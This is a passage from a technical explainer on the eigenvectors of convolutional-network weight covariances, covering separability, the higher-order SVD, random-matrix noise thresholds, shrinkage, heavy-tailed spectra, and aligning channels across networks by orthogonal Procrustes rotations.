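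The same symbol applies to vectors: if $a$ is a list of channel coefficients and $s$ is a spatial pattern, $a \otimes s$ is the filter that has the pattern $s$ on every input channel, multiplied by that channel's coefficient. The eigenvectors of $A \otimes B$ are products of this kind, and each eigenvalue is an eigenvalue of $A$ times an eigenvalue of $B$. Here $A$ has eigenvalue 4 for (1, 1) and 2 for (1, −1), while $B$ has 3 for (1, −1) and 1 for (1, 1). The leading eigenvector of $A \otimes B$ is therefore (1, 1) ⊗ (1, −1) = (1, −1, 1, −1), the same edge detector on both channels, with eigenvalue 12. The other three eigenvalues are 6, 4 and 2.

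For a convolutional layer the assumption reads

$$\Sigma_{\text{joint}}[(i,p),(j,q)] \approx \frac{1}{\tau}\,\Sigma_{\text{chan}}[i,j]\;\Sigma_{\text{space}}[p,q],$$

where $\tau$ is the average squared weight, which would otherwise count twice. Every pair of channels then has the same spatial covariance, up to a multiplier. A layer that looks for edges in one channel and averages over another violates the assumption.

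With 64 input channels and 3 by 3 grids, separability would reduce the number of independent parameters in the joint covariance from 166,176 to 2,124. But the measured covariance of a real layer will rarely be exactly separable. If the layer has 128 filters, at most 128 joint eigenvalues are nonzero, whereas the product form has 576 nonzero eigenvalues if both factors have full rank. The assumption makes more sense as a claim about the distribution the filters are sampled from, as in the Gaussian rainbow model.

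Trockman and colleagues tried a different Kronecker product, which splits a single grid into rows and columns and does not involve channels.

### Two layers that the separate covariances cannot tell apart

Let $a$ and $b$ be two channel directions and $s$ and $t$ two spatial patterns, all of length one. Layer X has the filters $a \otimes s$ and $b \otimes t$. Layer Y has $a \otimes t$ and $b \otimes s$. Both layers have the same spatial covariance and the same channel covariance:

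$$\Sigma_{\text{space}} = \frac{1}{2C_{\text{in}}}\big(ss^{\top} + tt^{\top}\big), \qquad \Sigma_{\text{chan}} = \frac{1}{2k^2}\big(aa^{\top} + bb^{\top}\big).$$

Yet the two layers detect different things. Suppose $a$ is the red channel, $b$ is the green channel, and $s$ and $t$ are the difference and sum of two neighbouring pixels, each scaled to length one. Layer X then responds to edges in red and to the overall amount of green, while layer Y responds to edges in green and to the overall amount of red. If a patch has red values of 1 and −1, measured from the average, and green values of zero, layer X's response is $\sqrt2$ and layer Y's is zero.

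The joint covariances do differ:

$$\Sigma_X = \tfrac12\big(aa^{\top}\!\otimes ss^{\top} + bb^{\top}\!\otimes tt^{\top}\big), \qquad \Sigma_Y = \tfrac12\big(aa^{\top}\!\otimes tt^{\top} + bb^{\top}\!\otimes ss^{\top}\big).$$

Rebuilding $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ from the two smaller matrices with the separability formula gives the same matrix in both cases, $\tfrac14(aa^{\top}+bb^{\top})\otimes(ss^{\top}+tt^{\top})$. This is the average of the two, and it describes a layer that uses all four combinations equally.

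The example is plausible, because a layer that detected sharp edges in brightness and broad patches of colour would have this kind of pairing.

### The higher-order singular value decomposition

Computing the eigenvectors of the channel and spatial covariances is most of the procedure that De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle named the higher-order singular value decomposition in *A Multilinear Singular Value Decomposition* (2000). The procedure applies to tensors, which are tables with any number of indices. The weights form a tensor with three indices if $p$ again runs over all $k^2$ positions.

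The procedure takes one index at a time. It unfolds the tensor into a matrix whose rows follow that index and whose columns run over all combinations of the others, and then finds the left singular vectors of the matrix. De Lathauwer and colleagues show that these are the eigenvectors of the matrix times its own transpose. For the input channels, this product is the channel covariance up to a constant, and for the positions it is the spatial covariance. With the output channels treated in the same way, the weights become

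$$W_{o,i,p} = \sum_{r,c,m} G_{r,c,m}\; u_r(o)\; a_c(i)\; s_m(p),$$

where $a_c$ are the channel eigenvectors, $s_m$ the spatial eigenvectors and $u_r$ the corresponding directions among the output channels. The table $G$, the core tensor, is as large as $W$. Its entry $G_{r,c,m}$ gives the strength with which output direction $r$ combines channel direction $c$ with spatial pattern $m$.

In an ordinary singular value decomposition, the matrix in the middle is diagonal, so each left vector goes with exactly one right vector. The core tensor is generally full. De Lathauwer and colleagues prove by counting degrees of freedom that some tensors can't be made diagonal by any choice of perpendicular directions. Any two slices of the core tensor along the same index are perpendicular, which is a weaker condition than being diagonal.

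The pairing of channels with patterns is in $G$. Squaring its entries and adding them up over $r$ gives a table with a row for each channel direction and a column for each spatial pattern. For the two layers above, the tables are

$$E_X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad E_Y = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with rows $a$, $b$ and columns $s$, $t$. (All eigenvalues tie in this example, so other choices of directions are equally valid.) The row totals are the channel eigenvalues and the column totals are the spatial eigenvalues, up to constants. They are the same for both layers and leave the entries undetermined.

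If the joint covariance is separable, each entry of this table equals its row total times its column total, divided by the grand total, as in a statistical table of two independent traits. Comparing a trained layer's table with this prediction would take little computation, but it would test the assumption only partially, because separability also requires that different combinations do not covary. Guth and Ménard do not report such a test for VGG-11.

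Some uses of the eigenvectors do not require separability. If the first five spatial eigenvectors account for 95% of the sum of the spatial eigenvalues, replacing each spatial filter with its closest combination of those five removes 5% of the total squared weight, regardless of how the layer pairs spatial patterns with channels. Dropping the weakest directions along several indices at once is slightly worse than the best approximation of the same size, but De Lathauwer and colleagues bound the loss. In their example with a 3 by 3 by 3 tensor, the error was 1.0880, and the smallest possible error was 1.0848. Kaushik and colleagues rely on this kind of compression when they decompose stacks of models one index at a time.

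### A network with the separation built in

Guth and Ménard enforce the separation by changing the network. In their factorised version of VGG, each convolutional layer first applies ten frozen spatial filters to every input channel. The filters are five of the recurring spatial eigenvectors and their negatives. A ReLU and batch normalisation follow, and then a pointwise (1 by 1) convolution mixes the results. Training adjusts only the pointwise weights in each layer.

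The negatives are included because the ReLU sets negative responses to zero. If a pattern gives the response $z$, the ReLU outputs $\max(z,0)$, and for the negative pattern it outputs $\max(-z,0)$. Their difference is $z$ and their sum is $|z|$, so no information is lost.

The position of the ReLU matters too, because without a ReLU between the frozen patterns and the learned mixing, the two would merge into an ordinary convolution. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) prove in *The Power of Linear Combinations* that a spatial convolution followed directly by a pointwise layer is equivalent to a single convolution whose filters are linear combinations of the original ones.

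In one respect, the factorised network satisfies the separability assumption exactly. Except where there is a pooling step, there is no nonlinearity between a pointwise layer and the next layer's frozen filters, so each input to a ReLU is the response to a filter $w \otimes f$, where $w$ is a row of the pointwise matrix and $f$ is a frozen pattern. Every row is combined with every pattern, so the covariance of these combined filters is a Kronecker product. If only $a \otimes s$ and $b \otimes t$ are useful, the network still has to compute $a \otimes t$ and $b \otimes s$, but the next pointwise matrix can select the useful pairs by giving the other two a weight of zero.

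The "channel" eigenvectors of the factorised network can mix channels with spatial patterns, much as eigenvectors of the joint covariance do. The pointwise matrix has $C_{\text{out}}$ rows and $10\,C_{\text{in}}$ columns, one for each combination of input channel and spatial pattern. With 64 input channels, each eigenvector of its covariance therefore has 640 coefficients. This covariance is 640 by 640, which is larger than the 576 by 576 joint covariance of an ordinary 3 by 3 layer with the same number of input channels. With 128 output channels, the pointwise matrix also has more weights to learn, 81,920 compared with 73,728 in the ordinary layer.

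Guth and Ménard write that the factorised network recovers most of the original performance, but they do not give the two accuracies side by side, so the size of the loss is unclear. They compare channel eigenvectors only in this modified network. An ordinary VGG might pair channels with positions in ways that the factorised one does not need, and good accuracy after factorisation would not rule this out.

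### Networks with frozen random spatial filters

If training mostly concerns the mixing of channels, the spatial filters might not need to be learned. Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* with random spatial filters that stay frozen during training. They used ResNets, a family of classifiers with shortcuts that let information skip layers, and split every convolution into a depthwise step, which applies nine spatial filters to each input channel, and a pointwise step, which mixes the channels. Networks that learned only the pointwise weights came close to the accuracy of fully trained ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the gap closed as the networks became wider. Networks that learned only the spatial filters did far worse. Guth and Ménard cite a 2022 version of this work as a precedent for their own.

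But the pointwise weights in this experiment can also learn spatial patterns. Nine random 3 by 3 grids almost certainly span the nine-dimensional space of such grids, so by Gavrikov and Keuper's result, a pointwise layer directly after them can combine them into any 3 by 3 filter on any channel. Cazenavette and colleagues chose nine so that the pointwise step would have as many weights as the original convolution. The learned part of the layer is then the original convolution in different coordinates.

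The choice of frozen filters still mattered. Accuracy dropped considerably when every channel received the same nine random filters. Cazenavette and colleagues attribute this to the filters covering too few spatial frequencies. Since nine independent filters can be combined into any other, part of the reason may be that training has difficulty reaching some combinations, and sharing the filters makes those combinations the same on every channel. Averaging filters did even worse, and filters that only copied the central pixel failed badly. Guth and Ménard also give every channel the same set, but theirs consists of perpendicular patterns taken from trained networks. A shared set may therefore be enough if it is well chosen, although nobody has compared the two sets in the same network.

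The ConvMixer experiments are harder to dismiss because this network already separates spatial filtering from channel mixing. It has only one spatial filter per channel, so the pointwise layer cannot rebuild an arbitrary filter on a given channel. With frozen random 8 by 8 filters, the network again performed only slightly worse than when fully trained. Cazenavette and colleagues suggest that many random filters together pick up all spatial frequencies, and that the learned mixing selects the useful ones.

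Gavrikov and Keuper measured the importance of channel mixing by freezing the random spatial filters of standard classifiers and training everything else. On ImageNet, networks with pointwise layers after their spatial ones lost between 3.2 and 8.2 percentage points of accuracy, while ResNet-18, which lacks such layers, lost 35.3 points. On CIFAR-10, the losses were 1.6 to 1.9 points with pointwise layers and at least 16 without them.

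Gavrikov and Keuper then added the missing mixing to a small ResNet, giving each layer $E$ times as many frozen random filters as before and a learned pointwise step directly after them. At $E = 128$ the network reached 91.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 61.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 91.6% and 60.8% for the ordinary version. A layer with $n$ input and $n$ output channels has $nE$ random filters of $9n$ weights each, so from $E = 9$ onwards they almost certainly span every possible filter, and the learned step can combine them into any filter an ordinary layer could learn. Gavrikov and Keuper attribute the small advantage to regularisation. They argue that random filters limit the patterns that their combinations can form, which reduces overfitting. But if the random filters span every possible filter, the limit can only lie in which combinations training reaches easily.

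Learning the spatial filters matters more when the filters are larger, as Gavrikov and Keuper found and as Trockman and colleagues' results with frozen filters also suggest. The frozen-filter results make it plausible that a network doesn't need learned spatial filters if it has enough learned channel mixing. But they give no information about the joint covariance of an ordinary trained layer, where the same weights both filter space and mix channels.

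### Keeping channels and positions together

The alternative is to flatten whole filters and work with the joint covariance, as Beaglehole and colleagues do. Its eigenvectors, the right singular vectors of the flattened weights, cover all the input channels, so they preserve which spatial pattern goes with which channel pattern without assuming separability. Layer X yields $a \otimes s$ and $b \otimes t$, or combinations of them, and layer Y yields $a \otimes t$ and $b \otimes s$.

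The singular values of the flattened weights describe how the layer acts on a single patch. The layer's action on a whole image has different singular values, which Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018) showed how to compute efficiently in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*. Their method treats the image as if it wrapped around at the edges. It takes the Fourier transform of every spatial filter, which gives the filter's response to waves of each frequency. For each frequency, it collects these responses in a matrix with one entry for each pair of input and output channels. The singular values of the full operation are the singular values of all these matrices combined. With $m$ input channels, $m$ output channels and an $n$ by $n$ image, there are $mn^2$ of them, compared with $m$ for the flattened weights.

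The patch matrix and the full operation can have different singular values even with a single channel and the filter (1, −1). The patch matrix has one singular value, $\sqrt2$. The singular values of the full operation range from 0 to 2. On a long row of pixels that alternate between 1 and −1, every output is 2 or −2, so the layer doubles the size of its input. On a uniform row, it outputs zero. Patches overlap, and a pixel contributes to as many as $k^2$ of them, so the largest singular value of the full operation can be from one to $k$ times that of the patch matrix.

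Sedghi and colleagues wanted to control how much a layer can amplify a signal, and the full operation is the right thing to study for this. Capping its singular values during training reduced the error of a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 6.2% to 5.3%. Capping the singular values of the flattened filters instead worked equally well at its best setting. Praggastis and colleagues prefer the patch view for describing what the filters detect, because comparing rows of the whole-image matrix mostly means comparing filters at different offsets, which is difficult to interpret.

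Layers X and Y have the same singular values in both views, so only their singular vectors distinguish them. On a uniform image, for instance, layer X responds only to green and layer Y only to red.

Keeping the pairing makes the covariance harder to estimate, because a layer has far fewer whole filters than spatial filters. The problem grows with the size of the grid. With 7 by 7 grids, a layer with 64 input and 128 output channels has only 128 whole filters, each with 3,136 dimensions, so much of the structure in the joint eigenvectors would be due to chance.

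## Telling learned directions from noise

The channel covariance, like the joint covariance, is estimated from too few samples. When a layer's learned grids are 1 by 1, each output channel provides only one weight vector, and most layers have about as many output channels as input channels. With 128 of each, there are only 128 vectors from which to estimate the covariance's 8,256 independent entries.

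A small sample has leading eigenvectors even when the weights have no preferred direction. Suppose we draw two vectors of length $\sqrt2$ at random angles in the plane. Their true covariance is the identity, but if they lie 60 degrees apart, the measured covariance has eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. The first eigenvector points halfway between the two vectors, and the variance along it is three times the variance along the second. Another draw would give a different direction.

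The size of this effect depends on the ratio

$$\gamma = \frac{\text{number of dimensions}}{\text{number of weight vectors}} .$$

The spatial covariance of VGG-11's second layer has 9 dimensions and is computed from 8,192 spatial filters, so $\gamma$ is about 0.001 and chance hardly matters. For a channel covariance with equal numbers of input and output channels, $\gamma$ is 1.

### The eigenvalues of random weights

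If the weights are independent, with mean zero and variance 1, every eigenvalue of their true covariance is 1. In a large layer, the measured eigenvalues nevertheless spread over the range

$$(1-\sqrt{\gamma})^2 \;\le\; \lambda \;\le\; (1+\sqrt{\gamma})^2 .$$

This is the Marchenko–Pastur law, published in 1967. The range is about 0.93 to 1.07 for the spatial covariance above, and 0 to 4 when $\gamma = 1$. If there are more dimensions than vectors, the surplus eigenvalues are exactly zero and the range applies to the others.

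To compare a trained layer with this range, Guth and Ménard divide its eigenvalues by the variance of the initial weights. This works only if the random part of the weights keeps its initial size. They trained without weight decay, a common penalty that shrinks all weights during training. With weight decay, the noise level would fall, and one would have to estimate it from the trained weights. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, estimated it by fitting a modified Marchenko–Pastur curve to the trained spectrum.

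### Learned directions on top of the noise

The spiked model adds a few learned directions to the random weights. It assumes that the weight vectors come from a distribution with covariance

$$I + \sum_r \beta_r\, v_r v_r^{\top},$$

where $\beta_r$ is the extra variance that training has produced along the direction $v_r$. Donoho, Gavish and Johnstone (2013), in *Optimal Shrinkage of Eigenvalues in the Spiked Covariance Model*, set out how such directions show up in a sample. If $\beta$ is greater than $\sqrt\gamma$, the direction produces an eigenvalue above the noise range, at

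$$\lambda = (1+\beta)\left(1+\frac{\gamma}{\beta}\right).$$

If $\beta$ is smaller, no eigenvalue separates from the noise. The threshold $(1+\sqrt\gamma)^2$ is therefore a limit on detection, and training may have strengthened some directions whose eigenvalues fall below it. At $\gamma = 1$, even a direction whose variance has nearly doubled produces no visible spike.

The observed eigenvalue $\lambda$ is larger than the true one, $1+\beta$, because noise adds to it. Guth and Ménard remove this bias by solving the equation for $\beta$, which shrinks each eigenvalue to

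$$\beta(\lambda) = \frac{\lambda-1-\gamma}{2} + \sqrt{\left(\frac{\lambda+1-\gamma}{2}\right)^2-\lambda}\qquad\text{if } \lambda > (1+\sqrt\gamma)^2,$$

and to zero otherwise. With $\gamma = 1$, the threshold is 4. An observed eigenvalue of 6 gives $2 + \sqrt{9-6}$, or about 3.73. Of the apparent excess of 5 over the initial variance, about a quarter was due to noise.

Shrinkage corrects the eigenvalue but leaves the eigenvector as it was. In the spiked model, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true direction is

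$$\cos^2 = \frac{\beta^2-\gamma}{\beta^2+\gamma\beta} .$$

For $\beta = 3.73$ and $\gamma = 1$, the squared cosine is about 0.73, an angle of 31 degrees. The spike is well above the threshold, yet more than a quarter of its eigenvector's squared length lies in directions orthogonal to the true one. Widening the layer does not help if $\gamma$ stays the same. As *A Guide for Sparse PCA* notes, the leading eigenvector converges to the true one only if the ratio of dimensions to samples goes to zero. In *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025) judge noise thresholds by a similar cosine, between the singular vectors of the signal and those of the observed weights.

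The problem is worse in Guth and Ménard's factorised VGG, whose learned matrices have ten columns per input channel. There, $\gamma$ is 10 in layers with equal numbers of input and output channels and 5 in layers that double the number of channels. The table shows one learned direction, with $\beta = 3.73$, at different values of $\gamma$.

| $\gamma$ | Noise range | Observed eigenvalue | Squared cosine |
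|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 to 1.73 | 4.86 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0 to 4 | 6.00 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 1.53 to 10.47 | 11.07 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 4.68 to 17.32 | 17.41 | 0.08 |

At $\gamma = 10$ the direction is barely above the threshold, and its estimated eigenvector is almost useless. To reach a squared cosine of 0.9, training must add 10 times the initial variance along a direction when $\gamma = 1$, and about 91 times when $\gamma = 10$. The strongest directions of a trained layer may well reach this level, but those near the threshold will not.

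### The choice of shrinkage

Guth and Ménard describe their shrinkage as optimal, citing Donoho and colleagues, who work through 26 measures of error and show that the best shrinkage depends heavily on which one is used. Simply inverting the bias is best for the operator norm, which measures only the largest error in any one direction. More shrinkage is best under other measures, because giving an eigenvector its full strength adds error when it points partly the wrong way. For an observed eigenvalue of 6 at $\gamma = 1$, the learned part is 3.73 under the operator norm, 2.73 under the sum of squared errors in the matrix entries, and 1.37 under Stein's loss, another standard measure. Donoho and colleagues also assume that $\gamma$ is at most 1, so their proofs do not cover a layer with $\gamma = 10$.

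The operator-norm formula jumps at the threshold from zero to about $\sqrt\gamma$, or 3.2 when $\gamma = 10$, even though the eigenvector of an eigenvalue just above the threshold is nearly unrelated to any true direction. In a real layer, the largest noise eigenvalue fluctuates around the threshold, so the last few directions counted as learned may be noise. Shrinkage for squared error has no such jump.

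### Effective rank

After shrinkage, Guth and Ménard summarise the number of learned directions by the effective rank, the average rank of the eigenvalues weighted by their size:

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\sum_k k\,\beta_k}{\sum_k \beta_k} .$$

Suppose that a layer with $\gamma = 1$ has observed eigenvalues 12, 6 and 4.5, and that all the others are below 4. The three shrink to 9.90, 3.73 and 2.00, and the rest to zero. The effective rank is

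$$\frac{1\times 9.90 + 2\times 3.73 + 3\times 2.00}{9.90+3.73+2.00} \approx 1.5 .$$

The effective rank is lower than the number of learned directions, which is three here. If $r$ directions are equally strong, the effective rank is $(r+1)/2$. It is also meaningful only after shrinkage, since a 128-dimensional identity matrix has an effective rank of 64.5 but no preferred direction. In Guth and Ménard's networks, the effective rank increases with depth, and training sets with more classes or more varied images give a larger number of relevant directions.

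### Eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues

Learned directions can also be hard to tell apart from one another. Suppose two perpendicular directions have true variances 3 and 2.9, and chance adds a covariance of 0.1 between them:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 2.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors of this matrix are about 32 degrees away from the true directions. If the variances were 3 and 1, the same error would rotate them by only 3 degrees. The rotation depends on the size of the error relative to the gap between the eigenvalues.

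In both cases the two eigenvectors still span the same plane. In a larger matrix, noise also tilts the plane, but the tilt depends on how far both eigenvalues are from the remaining ones, not on the small gap between them. When several eigenvalues are close together, one can therefore estimate the subspace their eigenvectors span and compare it between networks, but not the individual eigenvectors. Treating the fifth and sixth eigenvectors as separate features would give meaning to an arbitrary choice of axes.

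### Spectra of trained networks

Guth and colleagues examined trained spectra most closely in scattering networks, whose spatial filters are fixed wavelets and whose learned weights only mix channels. They trained several networks with three hidden layers on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights, aligned the networks' channels to common coordinates, and averaged their covariances. They then plotted the second layer's eigenvalues in order of rank.

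The leading eigenvalues decay exponentially with rank, and the rest form a flatter tail that matches the Marchenko–Pastur law. Pooling more networks flattened the tail further but left the exponential part in place. The flattening is expected if the tail is noise, because pooling adds weight vectors without adding dimensions. For example, pooling ten networks with $\gamma = 1$ lowers $\gamma$ to 0.1 and narrows the range of noise eigenvalues from 0–4 to 0.47–1.73. The exponential part was visible even in a single network, so it does not depend on pooling.

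Guth and colleagues tested which directions the network uses by projecting the layer's weight vectors onto the first $r$ eigenvectors and measuring test accuracy for different values of $r$. About 30 of the 128 directions were enough to preserve accuracy. The number of networks used to estimate the eigenvectors made no appreciable difference. Guth and Ménard likewise found that almost all of a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy came from the ranks at which two separately trained networks had similar eigenvectors.

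On ImageNet, Guth and colleagues studied a scattering network with ten hidden layers and a slightly modified ResNet-18. Both ranked the correct class in their top five for 89% of test images. Assuming the eigenvalues decay as $e^{-k/s}$, where $k$ is the rank, the scale $s$ grows with depth from about 10 to about 60 in both networks. Guth and colleagues expected deeper layers to need more directions because they respond to larger regions of the image. For an exponential decay, the effective rank is close to $s + \tfrac12$, so the two measures of dimension largely agree.

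Individual eigenvectors are hard to identify at a scale of 60, because successive eigenvalues differ by only 1.7%, while the chance error in an eigenvalue estimated from 512 Gaussian weight vectors is about 6%. Even at a scale of 10, neighbouring eigenvalues differ by less than 10%. In the deep layers, only blocks of many eigenvectors are likely to be reproducible.

The spiked model also fits these layers less well. Its formulas assume a small, fixed number of strong directions in a very large space, with a clear separation from the noise. An exponentially decaying spectrum has no such gap, and in ResNet-18 the Marchenko–Pastur tail is almost absent. One can still calculate the threshold, but it no longer separates two visibly different groups of eigenvalues.

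### Whether small singular values matter

The truncation test suggests that the directions with small eigenvalues are unnecessary. Thamm and colleagues found supporting evidence in image classifiers without looking at accuracy. In a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10 and a convolutional layer of a second network, the gaps between neighbouring singular values followed the distribution that random matrices produce. They also compared the entries of each right singular vector with the bell curve expected of a random direction, and found clear deviations only in the vectors with the largest singular values.

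Thamm and colleagues caution that weights can look random and still contain information. For example, if a network learns to perfectly copy another network that has random weights, its own weights will pass every test of randomness. The same group's *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (2022) reports experiments that set singular values to zero in trained networks. When some of the training labels were wrong, information and noise mixed in the spectrum, with no clear boundary between them.

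In language models, small singular values can matter. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, sorted the singular values of each weight matrix into ten equal groups and removed one group at a time. In some of Pythia's matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more harm than removing a group from the middle. In BERT, removing the smallest tenth before fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) had little effect, but removing it afterwards sharply reduced accuracy.

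Staats and colleagues suggest that training can store information by weakening a direction as well as strengthening it. If $\gamma$ is well below 1, a weakened direction can appear as an eigenvalue below the noise range. Guth and Ménard's formula sets every eigenvalue below the upper threshold to zero, so it would miss such a direction. When $\gamma = 1$, the noise range extends down to zero, so no eigenvalue can fall below it.

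The results for language models do not carry over directly to image classifiers. Staats and colleagues trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 and could remove the smallest 20% of its singular values with negligible loss. The loss was not negligible for a second version, trained so that its weights stayed close to their initial values. They also froze the first two layers of a network at their random starting weights and trained the rest. Removing the smallest 80% of the singular values from those two layers reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while the accuracy of an ordinary network fell only from 53.5% to 50%.

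Later layers can evidently depend on the details of random weights that training never changed. A truncation test therefore measures whether the network depends on a direction, not whether it learned that direction.

### The heavy-tailed reading

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney interpret the same spectra differently. In their theory of heavy-tailed self-regularization, training produces correlations at all scales, and the density of large eigenvalues follows a power law, $\rho(\lambda)\propto\lambda^{-\alpha}$. The exponent $\alpha$ then indicates how well a layer has learned, without test data. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) gives the usual interpretation, in which values from about 2 to 5 or 6 are associated with good generalisation and values below 2 may indicate overfitting.

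A power law is hard to distinguish from an exponential decay over a short range of ranks. If $\alpha = 3$, the eigenvalue at rank $k$ is proportional to $k^{-1/2}$, so the tenth eigenvalue is 32% of the first. With an exponential decay of scale 10, it is 41%. The curves separate clearly only at later ranks. The thirtieth eigenvalue is 18% of the first under the power law and 6% under the exponential, but noise may dominate by that rank.

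Thamm and colleagues found no power laws in most of the networks they tested. Guth and colleagues argue that correlations between weights explain the departures from the Marchenko–Pastur law. In a CIFAR-10 scattering network with seven hidden layers, more than 25% of the sixth layer's eigenvalues lay outside the noise range. After they rescaled the weights to undo the estimated covariance, only 8% did, so the covariance accounts for most of the excess but not all of it.

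The shape of the weight matrix complicates any comparison of exponents. Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, point out that the aspect ratio $\gamma$ alone changes how heavy-tailed a spectrum looks, so a well-trained layer can appear poorly trained because its matrix is long and narrow. To correct for this, they average the spectra of smaller blocks that all have the same proportions. For a convolutional layer, they take these blocks from the channel matrix at each filter position.

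Two papers from late 2026 disagree about what the spectra predict. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, including Mahoney, 2026) derives a score from the weights of a network's final layer. Lower scores are better, and across a large set of ImageNet classifiers the score's rank correlation with accuracy was −0.71. The score failed for vision transformers and for models that randomly switch off inputs to the final layer during training.

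In that comparison, the score depends only on the ratio of the eigenvalues' arithmetic mean to their geometric mean. This ratio is smallest when all eigenvalues are equal, so the more accurate classifiers tended to have flatter final-layer spectra. The geometric mean is very sensitive to small eigenvalues, which truncation discards. The result supports the idea that a spectrum can predict accuracy, but it does not show that a heavier tail is always better.

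In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) tested the exponent by changing one layer at a time. They trained 100 fully connected networks to recognise handwritten digits, with an average accuracy of 96.8%. For three of the middle layers, resetting the layer to its own initial weights reduced accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, although the exponent often moved far outside the supposedly good range. Giving the same layer new random weights reduced accuracy to about chance, yet the exponents were similar in both cases. In a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet, they again found no relation between a randomised layer's exponent and the network's accuracy.

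These experiments show that a good exponent is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. They do not rule out the correlation that Wilson and colleagues measured among networks trained in the ordinary way. Mason-Williams and colleagues attribute such regularities partly to the usual choice of initial weights.

In some layers of the digit networks, restoring the initial weights made little difference, even though it erased everything the layer had learned, including its spikes. A large eigenvalue therefore shows that training strengthened a direction, but the rest of the network may not need it. Initial weights and newly drawn random weights have the same expected covariance, the identity up to scale, but only the initial weights work with the other trained layers. Truncation disrupts a layer less than drawing new weights does, because each filter keeps its coefficients along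 the remaining directions.

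## Comparing the channel eigenvectors of different networks

The spatial eigenvectors of two networks can be compared directly because both networks use the same grid, so the top left weight of a filter means the same thing in each. Channels have no such shared meaning after the first layer. For example, the seventeenth channel entering the third layer is the output of the seventeenth neuron of the second layer (a neuron here is one output channel together with its filter). That neuron was trained from random initial weights, and the seventeenth neuron of another network computes something else. A channel eigenvector is a list of coefficients on these channels, so two networks can learn the same feature but represent it with unrelated coefficients.

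*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) found that the raw coordinates of networks trained from different seeds have little in common (a seed fixes the random choices in a training run). Li and Ni ran ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 images and took the features that enter the final layer. For each feature they estimated a reliability, the share of the differences between images that would reappear in a network trained from another seed. The reliability was 0.003 in the raw coordinates. After they rotated the networks' features onto one another, it rose to 0.813 on images they had not used to find the rotation. The networks had learned much the same information but expressed it along different axes.

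Guth and Ménard compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. The first-layer weight eigenvectors matched directly because both networks take the same pixels as input, but the second-layer eigenvectors matched only after alignment.

### Finding the rotation

Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of activations that image $x$ produces at the input of some layer, and $\phi'(x)$ the corresponding list in a second network. Even if the two lists look nothing alike, we can compare which images are similar in each network. The kernel $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(y)$, the dot product of the activations for images $x$ and $y$, measures this similarity. Several groups have found that the kernels of independently trained networks are close.

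If the kernels were exactly equal, every image's activations would have the same length in both networks, and every pair of images would be separated by the same angle. Two sets of vectors with the same lengths and angles can differ only by a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. (The literature calls both "rotations".) So there is a matrix $A$, with $A^{\top}A$ equal to the identity, for which

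$$\phi'(x) \approx A\,\phi(x).$$

The best $A$ minimises the average of $\|A\phi(x)-\phi'(x)\|^2$ over images. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which Peter Schönemann solved in 1966. One computes the cross-covariance of the two sets of activations, takes its singular value decomposition, and drops the singular values:

$$M = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(x)\,\phi(x)^{\top}\big] = USV^{\top}, \qquad A = UV^{\top}.$$

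In a convolutional network the average also runs over image locations, and the same $A$ applies at every location.

When the activations rotate, the weights applied to them rotate in the same way. Suppose a neuron $w$ in the first network's next layer and a neuron $w'$ in the second's compute the same thing, so that $w\cdot\phi(x) = w'\cdot\phi'(x)$ for every image. Replacing $\phi'(x)$ by $A\phi(x)$ gives $w\cdot\phi(x) = (A^{\top}w')\cdot\phi(x)$, so $w' = Aw$. If whole populations of neurons correspond in this way, their covariances satisfy $C' = ACA^{\top}$, and each eigenvector $v$ of the first matrix becomes $Av$ in the second. One therefore compares the first network's $C$ with $A^{\top}C'A$, the second network's covariance rotated back.

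A case with two channels shows each step. Two images have activations (2, 0) and (0, 1) in the first network, and (1.2, 1.6) and (−0.8, 0.6) in the second. (Negative values can occur because batch normalisation follows the ReLU in these networks.) The lengths are 2 and 1 in both networks, and the two images are at right angles in both. The cross-covariance is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & -0.4 \\ 1.6 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

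so $V$ is the identity and $A$ is the first factor, a rotation by about 53 degrees. Now let the next layer's weight covariances be

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C' = \begin{pmatrix} 2.08 & 1.44 \\ 1.44 & 2.92 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The leading eigenvectors of $C$ and $C'$ are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of only 0.6. Rotating $C'$ back gives $A^{\top}C'A = C$, so the leading eigenvectors then coincide. With hundreds of channels, the cosine before this rotation would typically be close to zero.

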